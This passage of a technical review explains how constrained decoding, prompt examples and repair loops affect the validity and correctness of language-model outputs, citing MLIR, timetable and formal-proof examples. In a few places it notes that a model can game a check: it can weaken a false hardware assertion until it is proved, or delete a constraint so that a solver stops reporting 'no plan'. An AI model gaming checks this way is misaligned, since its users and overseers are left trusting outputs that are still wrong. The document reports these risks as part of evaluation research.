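| Three complete timetables without clashes | The total effect of ordinary examples |
| The same timetables with teachers and rooms shuffled so that clashes occur | Whether models learn anything about clashes from the examples |
| Short examples that each show one construct | The effect of vocabulary without composition |
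| Three clash-free timetables in which as many lessons share teachers and rooms as in the task | The effect of seeing similar combinations |

The shuffled timetables apply the method of Min and colleagues to a hard constraint. If shuffled and correct timetables reduce syntactic errors equally and lead to the same clash rate, the models are using only the examples' form. A higher clash rate with the shuffled timetables could mean either that correct arrangements of lessons help or that bad ones do harm, so researchers should compare both sets with the unrelated text.

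The experiment would need several hundred timetables for each prompt. Suppose examples reduce the conditional failure rate at the clash check from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the experiment would need about 290 timetables to reach that check with each prompt. If 40% failed earlier checks, the model would have to write about 490 for each prompt. The timetables should come from different scheduling problems, because repeated attempts at one problem tend to fail in the same way.

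As with the circuit models, researchers should compare clash rates only on problems where the model usually writes a parseable timetable, whichever prompt it is given. They could then repeat the experiment with the same examples and 40 lessons to see whether the benefit shrinks as the task grows.

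## What can rules enforced during generation guarantee?

Examples in the prompt make some errors less common. Constrained decoding can prevent errors entirely, but only if a program can check the relevant rules before the output is finished.

### One token at a time

A constrained decoder repeats the same steps for every token:

1. A parser works out where the text so far stands in the grammar, such as inside a record and just after the field name "hour".
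2. The decoder finds every token that could still lead to a valid output.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It samples one token and updates the parser.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write this as a formula. Let h be the prompt and the text so far, π(a | h) the model's probability for token a, and A(h) the set of allowed tokens. The new probability of an allowed token is

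q(a | h) = π(a | h) / α(h),

where α(h), the "feasible mass", is the total probability that the model gave to all the tokens in A(h).

Suppose a model is writing the school's JSON timetable and has already put Okafor with class 7A at nine on Monday. It is now writing Okafor's Monday lesson with 8B and has reached the hour, which should be 10. Each digit is one token. For the first digit, the model gives a probability of 80% to 2, 15% to 9 and 5% to 1. After a 2, it gives 95% to 7 and the rest to 0 or 1. After a 9 it always ends the number, and after a 1 it always writes 0.

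| Rule enforced | Hour 27 | Hour 20 or 21 | Hour 9 | Hour 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 4% | 15% | 5% |
| Hours from 1 to 24 | 0% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Hours from 8 to 16 | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Hours from 8 to 16, no double booking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Limiting the hour to 1–24 allows the 2 in 27, because 20 is a legal hour, and then blocks the 7. Limiting it to the school day blocks the 2 immediately, because no legal hour starts with 2. But under this rule, Okafor has two lessons at nine in three out of four timetables, because the grammar describes each record separately. To prevent this, the decoder has to keep a list of who and what is already taken at each hour.

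Checking the vocabulary at every step takes time. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to answer mathematics problems with constrained decoding as with a plain prompt. The overhead depends heavily on the software.

### Why the guarantee weakens

The difficult step is finding the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. This is manageable for a grammar because a parser can tell from the text so far which brackets are open and which field comes next. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a program can also prepare a compact representation of all the valid continuations in advance. But the guarantee covers only outputs that finish. If the model reaches its token limit first, the file is valid up to that point but lacks its closing brackets.

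Enforcing type rules also requires tracking what the output has declared so far. For example, x + 1 is valid only if x exists and is a number, a condition that an ordinary grammar can't express.

Requirements on the whole output are even harder to enforce. Tracking which hours are taken prevents clashes but not dead ends, where a legal early lesson leaves no possible hour for a later one. To avoid dead ends, the decoder would have to check before each token whether the timetable could still be completed, which is itself a timetabling problem. It could also keep the list open until 7A had four mathematics lessons, but that wouldn't ensure there was room for the fourth.

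Some checks, such as simulating a circuit, need the finished output. Ahmed and colleagues give the ideal probability of the next token when the complete output must pass a check:

p(a | h, pass) = p(a | h) · p(pass | h, a) / p(pass | h).

Calculating p(pass | h, a) exactly requires considering every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. Generating complete outputs and keeping those that pass avoids the calculation, but if one output in a thousand passes, getting a passing output takes a thousand attempts on average.

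Ahmed and colleagues instead estimate the probability from a sampled continuation and the gradient of the verifier, which measures how small changes in the text would affect its score. Their outputs had the required tone or topic with a probability above 95%, which isn't a guarantee. The method also needs a gradient, and a simulator that returns only pass or fail doesn't have one.

### How blocking tokens distorts the output

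Ordinary constrained decoding allows any token that could still lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to produce one from there. In the example with hours from 1 to 24, the model would write a legal hour 24% of the time without the rule. If we discarded the illegal timetables and tried again, 17% of the results would have hour 20 or 21, 63% would have hour 9 and 21% would have hour 10. Constrained decoding gives 20 or 21 in 80% of cases, because it accepts 2 as the first digit before it blocks 7 as the second.

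In general, if an output z is valid, constrained decoding changes its probability from p(z) to

p(z) / (α(h₁) · α(h₂) · … · α(h_T)),

with one feasible mass for each of its T tokens. The outputs that gain most are those that pass through points where the model thought a legal continuation unlikely. Hours 20 and 21 had a feasible mass of 5% at the second digit, so their probability rose from 4% to 80%, while that of hour 10 didn't change.

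Reddy and colleagues argue that such distortions add up. Models are often more likely to start an answer with a word such as "Ok", so even the opening brace of a JSON object can have a low probability. In their example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer in JSON. It answered 27 with constrained decoding, but correctly answered 14 when it first wrote an unconstrained draft.

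The draft made the JSON tokens more likely, but it also let the model work through the problem before answering. The wrong answer, 27, is the value of 2x − 1, one step before the solution. The paper's larger gains, such as a rise from 15.2% to 39.0% on school mathematics problems for a model with 1 billion parameters, probably also came partly from the chance to reason rather than entirely from less distortion.

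### Three layers of rules for compiler code

In *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, Rath (2026) measured what each level of rules adds. The study uses MLIR, a family of languages that compilers for machine-learning software use internally. Each language, called a dialect, has its own operations, and public training data contains very little MLIR. Rath tested SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 200 tasks in a dialect for arithmetic and functions and 125 in one for linear algebra. Every prompt included three worked examples.

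The rules came automatically from the official machine-readable description of each dialect:

- **Grammar:** each operation must have the right form and number of inputs.
- **Types:** integer addition, for example, accepts only integer types.
- **Scope:** a program may use a value only after defining it, and with the type it was given.

The decoder enforced the grammar and type rules by blocking tokens that would break them. The scope check ran only on finished programs, and each failure led to another attempt, up to five retries. The table shows how many programs the dialect's official verifier accepted in one run. Gains are in percentage points over the row above, with 95% confidence intervals where the study reports them.

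| Rules | Arithmetic | Gain | Linear algebra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | – | 52.0% | – |
| Grammar | 44.5% | 24.5 (17.5 to 31.5) | 64.0% | 12.0 |
| Grammar and types | 45.5% | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.5) | 73.6% | 9.6 (4.8 to 15.2) |
| Grammar, types and scope | 52.0% | 6.5 (2.0 to 11.0) | 77.6% | 4.0 (0.0 to 8.0) |

The type rules made a clear difference only in linear algebra, and the scope check only in arithmetic. The errors that each of them targets show the same pattern:

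| Rules | Declaration errors, arithmetic (of 200) | Syntax errors, linear algebra (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Grammar | 51 | 19 |
| Grammar and types | 61 | 0 |
| Grammar, types and scope | 37 | 0 |

A declaration error here means using a value that doesn't exist or has a different type. The type rules reduced syntax errors in linear algebra from 19 to 0, and the scope check reduced declaration errors in arithmetic from 61 to 37. However, both kinds of error were already rare before the decoder enforced any rules.

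Declaration errors probably rose in part because earlier errors no longer hid them. Without rules, 156 of the 200 arithmetic programs failed with errors the study doesn't classify, and these could have hidden declaration errors. But among programs that either passed or had a declaration error, the share with a declaration error also rose, from 7% to 36%. Programs that were grammatical only because the decoder enforced the rules apparently either were worse in other ways or came from harder tasks.

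The rise in syntax errors is stranger, since a perfect grammar would leave none in a finished program. The grammar probably allowed combinations that MLIR's parser rejects, because the type rules removed all 19 syntax errors. The 37 remaining declaration errors presumably come from programs that used up their retries.

Rath also tried to enforce scope during generation. In theory, this decoder accepts exactly the same programs as the version with retries, but in a test with ten prompts, only 20% of its outputs parsed, and generation took about 44 times as long. A token can contain part of a name, so the decoder sometimes started a name that no defined value had, then wrote unlikely text until it reached the token limit.

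Enforcing the grammar by blocking tokens worked much better than checking programs afterwards. The verifier accepted 52.0% of SmolLM2's arithmetic programs when the decoder blocked tokens, compared with 24.5% when the model wrote freely with the same number of retries, a difference of 27.5 points (confidence interval 20.0 to 35.0). Any distortion from blocking did less harm than the shortage of valid programs without it.

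The gains in validity don't carry over fully to correctness. Rath ran the accepted programs for the hand-written tasks on random inputs. In arithmetic, 43 of 68 (63%) computed the right function, but in linear algebra only 8 of 22 (36%) did. Thirteen of those 22 declared the wrong inputs or outputs, for example by leaving out an output argument. In a smaller test on ten linear-algebra tasks, adapting the test program to each declaration raised the number of correct results from two to seven, which shows that many of the programs did the right calculation but declared the wrong interface.

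### Does structure make answers worse?

Several studies have found that enforcing a format lowers accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared free answers with constrained JSON for eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a reading test, all six models trained to follow instructions scored 2 to 11 percentage points lower with JSON. Phi-3 fell from 72.8% to 63.2%. Three of the five base models, which lack this training, also did worse on this test, although the paper says that base models often benefit. Llama 3 8B, a base model, rose from 42.5% to 59.6%.

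Schall and de Melo attribute the losses to low confidence. When only the unconstrained answer was right, the model had assigned a lower probability to the first token of its JSON answer. This fits their explanation, but a model is likely to be less confident whenever it is wrong, whatever the cause.

Their scoring also favoured free text, because an answer counted as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it, which gave longer answers more chances to match. Accuracy also depended on the prompt. When the decoder enforced JSON but the prompt didn't mention it, the base version of Mistral 7B fell from 71.5% to 4.6% accuracy.

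Rath did not reproduce this loss of accuracy. The grammar raised the share of accepted programs by 24.5 points for SmolLM2 and 20.0 points (14.0 to 26.0) for Phi-3.5-mini. Rath concludes that modern methods of constraining output avoid the problem, but the two experiments measured different things. An MLIR program generated without constraints fails if it breaks the grammar, while an unconstrained answer in the reading test had no format to break. Rath's result shows that a grammar helps when the output has to be valid anyway, but not that answers in a required format are as accurate as unconstrained ones.

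Researchers have to keep the prompt the same to separate the decoder's effect from the prompt's. *The Format Tax* (2026) did this for questions that models answered correctly in free text. When the prompt asked for a structured format, 24.1% of those answers became wrong without constrained decoding and 25.9% with it, so nearly all of these errors came from asking for the format. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), that study also found little or no loss in most closed-weight models, and another study found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

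Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further in *Constrained Decoding* and prove that constrained decoding can't lower expected accuracy if the prompt and required format stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the rules. The proof uses the same formula that shows the distortion. Feasible mass is never greater than 1, so dividing by it never makes a valid output less likely. In the timetable example, hour 10 has a 5% probability with or without a rule limiting hours to 1–24.

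The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare constrained decoding with. It does at least as well as free generation if invalid outputs count as wrong. It can do worse than discarding invalid outputs and trying again, which would raise the hour 10 figure to 21%. It can also do worse than free generation when a person or a lenient program can read the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tested constrained decoding on puzzles that ask for the last letters of four names. With the same reasoning and JSON format, it raised the accuracy of all six Qwen models by 1 to 3 points. Rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters, helped more consistently than rules about the format.

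Whether the model reasons inside the JSON or before it can matter more. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON and 91.6% when it reasoned in plain text first, although Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside the JSON. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposed a simple way to let the model reason first, which leaves it unconstrained until it finishes reasoning and constrains only the final answer.

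Very small models may be an exception. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) reports that Ray, in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), found that enforcing a schema on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters made every output valid but lowered answer accuracy. Ray recommends reporting the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately, which would also show how errors move from one category to another.

### Valid files with the wrong contents

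*SLOT* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example of valid format with poor contents. The study had models turn short texts into JSON and measured how similar in meaning the values in each field were to a reference. On one dataset, all the outputs of Qwen2.5 14B with the constrained decoder XGrammar matched the schema, but content similarity was only 53.5%. With another decoder, Outlines, the same model also matched every schema and scored 79.3%. A larger Qwen model scored about 81% with either decoder, so the low score isn't typical of XGrammar.

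In one error from the paper, the text describes a coffee shop called Giraffe near The Rice Boat, but the model gave the name as "The Rice Boat" and the nearby place as "Giraffe". The schema can't catch the swap because it only requires each field to contain text.

Fine-tuning and constrained decoding worked best together. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned for the conversion and constrained by XGrammar, averaged 99.5% on schema matching and 94.0% on content.

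Even the guarantee of a valid format fails if the decoder can't handle the schema. For complex reports of software problems, the three largest open models matched the schema in 76% to 78% of outputs with Outlines and 97% to 99% with XGrammar. Schemas that were deeply nested or had many optional fields sometimes took so long to compile that generation timed out. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B matched 52.2% of these schemas by itself and 15.4% with Outlines.

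Decoders may also accept a schema but enforce only part of it. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) therefore tests six decoders on real schemas and measures separately how many schemas each decoder accepts and how many its outputs satisfy.

Rules can also be too strict. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues fails if the rules exclude the correct answer. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) derived its grammars from training examples that lacked some of the combinations in the test, so constrained decoding sometimes did worse than free generation. Rath's grammar also left out some operations. On 25 tasks that needed them, SmolLM2 solved none with constraints and three without.

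Decoders for full programming languages usually have to allow some invalid programs or block some valid ones. Rath mentions several that check types or scope during generation, including Synchromesh for SQL and Python, and a type-checking decoder that substantially reduced type errors. *Language Models Need Some Space*, presented at a programming-language conference in 2026, argues that decoders should exclude every invalid program, but finds that overly strict rules can make models considerably worse at writing working code. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the language the model learned and the smaller language the rules allow.

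## Which errors can a model repair when told about them?

Constrained decoding can't enforce a requirement that a program can check only on the finished output. A repair loop starts from a finished output, so it can at least report such failures to the model. After each correction, the loop reruns all the checks from the first, and it stops when the output passes or the attempts run out.

How much an error message helps depends on the check that produced it. For the school timetable, the messages might contain the following:

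| Error | Check | Content of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | Parser | The line where parsing stopped |
| Room stored as text in one place and as a number in another | Type checker | The two places that disagree |
| Okafor in two rooms at nine | Clash check | The two lessons, but not which one to move |
| No possible hour for 7A's fourth mathematics lesson | Test of the whole | The missing lesson, but not the earlier choices that left no room for it |

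Even a line number can point to the wrong place, because a parser may not detect a bracket missing from the first record until it reaches the end of the file. A failed software test may show only that a program printed 12 instead of 15, and the cause could be anywhere in the code.

### Removing an error without fixing the program

Nogueira and colleagues gave mostly small models up to two rounds of feedback on their contest programs. They counted a compile error as fixed if the new program passed every test, and as partially fixed if the error was gone but the program still failed.

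| Compile error | Not fixed | Partially fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Nonexistent field or method | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.3% |
| Unmet type requirement (Rust) | 18.1% | 69.0% | 13.0% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Uninitialized variable | 21.8% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
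| Broken memory-ownership rule (Rust) | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |

Six of these errors have fix rates between 12.4% and 15.4%. The rates for undeclared variables, undeclared functions and type mismatches are much lower. The researchers say the rates differ because a missing import needs one local edit, while the other repairs depend on how the program uses a variable or value elsewhere.

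When given feedback, models removed 86% of undeclared function errors, 80% of missing import errors and two thirds of type mismatches. Among programs that no longer had the error, about 15% passed every test if the error had been a missing import, compared with 9% for an undeclared function and 7% for an undeclared variable.

So "partially fixed" largely measures other faults in the program, which the compile error had masked or the repair may have introduced. Undeclared variables make up a larger share of errors on harder problems, where programs probably have more hidden faults, so the 5.3% fix rate for undeclared variables doesn't mean that models couldn't declare a variable.

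Models fully fixed fewer of the programs that crashed while running, roughly 3% to 10% depending on the error. The paper's text and table give slightly different figures.

### Error messages and counterexamples

Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026), in *From Language to Logic*, compared repairs of syntax with repairs of meaning. They had Qwen3.5-35B write hardware assertions for 192 benchmark circuits and sent each assertion to JasperGold, a commercial tool that tries to prove statements about circuits. If an assertion didn't compile, the model received the error message. If an assertion compiled but was false, the model received a counterexample, a sequence of signal values for which the assertion fails. Each task allowed up to three rounds of verification.

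The model corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures. Of the 101 tasks whose first assertions included a false one, it fully recovered only 20.

One of the repairs shows why syntax errors are easier to fix. The model had compared a whole range of array elements with zero in a single expression, which JasperGold rejected. The model then compared the elements one at a time, and the tool proved the revised assertion. That edit required no understanding of the circuit. A counterexample might show that a signal is high in the fifth clock cycle when the assertion requires it to be low, but the cause could be a wrong delay, a wrong signal name or a misunderstanding of how the circuit resets.

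Even the count of 20 recoveries may be too high. A proof shows that an assertion is true of the circuit, not that it expresses the English description, so a model can repair a false assertion by weakening it. The system screened out assertions that hold only because their triggering condition never occurs, but a weak assertion can also pass that test.

The model also needed information that the messages didn't contain. In a test on 36 circuits, removing the repair loop lowered the share of assertions that JasperGold proved from 82.0% to 64.7%. Removing the tools that look up how signals are connected lowered it further, to 58.4%.

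### Errors that produce no message

A revision loop can't repair an error that no check reports. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, write programs to solve scheduling problems and logic puzzles. If a program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times.

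In a closer analysis of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, revision removed most of the crashes and most of the cases with no plan. Wrong plans persisted, but programs that returned them had run normally and so triggered no revision. The result therefore doesn't show that the models were unable to repair wrong plans.

The researchers examined 80 faulty programs by hand and found that most had a wrongly defined constraint. One set a meeting time to 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver can satisfy such a constraint and still return a bad plan.

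Sending the model the message "No plan found" is also risky, because the model can pass the check by deleting whichever constraint ruled out every plan. The output is then still wrong, but the check no longer detects it.

Revision didn't remove the effect of difficulty either. For Python programs with revision, the success rate on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the rate on the fifth with the fewest in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem type.

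### Detection and correction

Without an external check, a model has to find its own errors before it can correct them. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured these two steps separately in *Detection Without Correction*. Five models answered mathematics and science questions, then either reviewed their own answers or debated them with other copies of the same model. The researchers counted any changed answer as a detection.

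The share of answers that models changed ranged from about 1% to about 22%. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

A high rate of wrong changes does not necessarily lower accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, but its own totals appear to contradict this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it made 126 changes, about 43 of which produced a correct answer. Its accuracy still fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so it must have lost at least as many correct answers as it gained.

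An exact checker prevents that loss because an output that passes is never revised. It also detects the errors, so the model only has to correct them. The 53% to 94% range is a poor estimate of how often correction would fail, since a checker's message gives the model information that these models didn't have.

### One round of repair on Raft

Dubray tested correction with unusually detailed feedback. None of the 20 JavaScript specifications of Etcd Raft had passed every check on the first attempt. For each one, the model received its own code and every recorded step the specification got wrong, with the starting state, the state the real system reached and the state the specification produced. If the specification broke an invariant, the model also received a state that violated it. The model had one chance to rewrite the code, and Dubray then ran all the checks again.

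| Model | Steps reproduced before repair, out of 97 | After repair | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95–97 | 97 in all five | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83–93 | 97 in two, 95 in three | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83–95 | Fell to 59, 47 and 47 in three | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49–93 | 93 in all five | 0 of 5 |

Fable repaired four of its five specifications by adding the missing limit on committed log entries without changing anything else. Opus made slower progress.

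Haiku improved and then stalled. All five of its specifications failed the same four steps, which involved votes. The feedback included the correct result for each of those steps, but not the rule that produces it.

Sonnet's rewrites corrected the steps in the feedback but broke many that had worked. One specification went from 95 correct steps to 59. Another rewrite stopped a specification from violating its invariant but made it agree much less with the real system. A loop that retested only the reported errors would have counted these repairs as successes.

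Dubray acknowledges that these patterns could change if the experiment were repeated, since it used five specifications per model and one round of repair. On the much simpler spinlock, Sonnet's first repair reproduced 17 of 28 steps, but two later runs reproduced all 28. Haiku reproduced six steps and did not improve over three rounds.

Feedback that includes the right answers also lets a model memorize them. Dubray checked the spinlock repairs for memorization by testing ten situations that the recorded steps didn't cover, and every successful repair handled them correctly. This test was easy because the lock's state should stay the same in all ten. The code was more convincing evidence, since the repaired versions contained no table of memorized answers and the release action now depended on who held the lock instead of on a private record.

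### Why fixing one part can break another

A model that rewrites a whole file can introduce errors anywhere, including in parts that were correct. Suppose again that any two lessons in a timetable of 40 clash with a probability of 0.2%. A new timetable then has a 79% chance of containing at least one clash. Moving one lesson creates 39 new pairs, so the chance of a new clash is 7.5%.

Small edits can still cause trouble if the parts depend heavily on one another. Let m be the average number of new clashes that each repair creates. Removing one clash, then the clashes caused by removing it, and so on, takes on average

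1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

repairs, provided that m is less than 1. In the timetable of 40 lessons, m is about 0.08, so each original clash takes about 1.08 repairs. If rooms and teachers are so scarce that m is 0.9, it takes ten. If m is 1 or more, the expected number of repairs has no limit.

However, some errors that first appear after a repair are old faults that an earlier failure had masked. We can distinguish them from errors the repair introduced by comparing the two versions only on checks that ran on both. In Dubray's experiment, the replay had run before and after the repair, so the repair did cause Sonnet's losses.

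The obvious precautions are to ask for small edits, rerun every check and keep the old version if the new one is worse. Systems with many agents also have to prevent conflicting edits. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes how FormaTheoria, a system for translating mathematics into checkable code, does this. Its agents work on independent tasks in parallel but take turns making changes that could affect the whole project. This arrangement was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks.

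### Two large projects that passed their checks

The strongest evidence that AI systems can make a very large output consistent comes from mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, dozens of AI agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language whose kernel, a small program, checks every logical step.

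The other example is a port of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic. In July, Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool.

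Both projects had much more help than a model that writes a single answer:

| | Classification proof | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Original to follow | Published proofs | The working Zig program |
| Main checks | Lean's kernel | Rust compiler, tests with a million assertions, AI reviewers |
| Plan | Map of milestones and sources | Guides to translating Zig patterns and managing memory |
| Human direction | Engineers and mathematicians | Sumner, who monitored the agents on most days |

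Lean makes consistency easier because it replaces one check of the whole with many checks of parts. Once the kernel accepts a theorem, other proofs can rely on its statement regardless of how it was proved. An agent can therefore rewrite the proof without breaking anything else, as long as the statement stays the same. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final theorem mean what mathematicians intend, since the kernel can't check that.

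The published proof also gave the agents a way to divide the work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the map that the agents received at the start and lists 31 human contributors. But Axiom reports 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the project used a different argument.

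Bun had no exact check of the whole program, because even a million assertions can't cover everything a program might do. Its tests were still unusually useful, because they were written in TypeScript rather than Zig and so worked on both the old and new versions. The old version also served as a reference for how the new one should behave.

Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others, working separately, looked for bugs. In one case, the code compiled but freed memory that another part of the program was still using. A reviewing agent caught the error from the code changes alone.

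The first attempt at the full port failed within minutes because the agents were overwriting one another's work. Sumner had the instructions changed to ban the commands that caused this. After the agents translated the files, none of the code worked, and at an early stage the compiler reported more than 16,000 errors. Further loops dealt with the compiler errors, individual commands and failing tests. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the process that generated the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

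### Why single-attempt failure rates don't limit these systems

A system that can check parts separately can fix errors one part at a time instead of having to get everything right at once. Suppose a task has 100 parts and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently. The chance that a single attempt gets all 100 right is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. If an exact checker tests each part and the model retries only those that fail, the task takes about 143 part attempts on average. With up to ten attempts per part, the chance of finishing is 99.9%.

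This calculation depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 5% of faulty parts. About 2% of the accepted parts are then faulty, and the chance that all 100 are correct falls to 12%. More attempts can't help, because the checker hasn't flagged the remaining faulty parts for retry.

The model must also have some chance of getting each part right. If it can't work out a rule, as may have happened with Haiku and the Raft votes, retrying won't help. Someone also has to divide the task so that parts that pass separately work together. The published proofs and the Zig program already provided most of that division before the agents began.

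We can't tell from either project how often this approach succeeds, since companies are more likely to announce large projects that worked than ones they abandoned. A new school timetable would also have no original to follow. But a program can check every pair of lessons exactly and identify any two that clash, which is more than most software tests can do.
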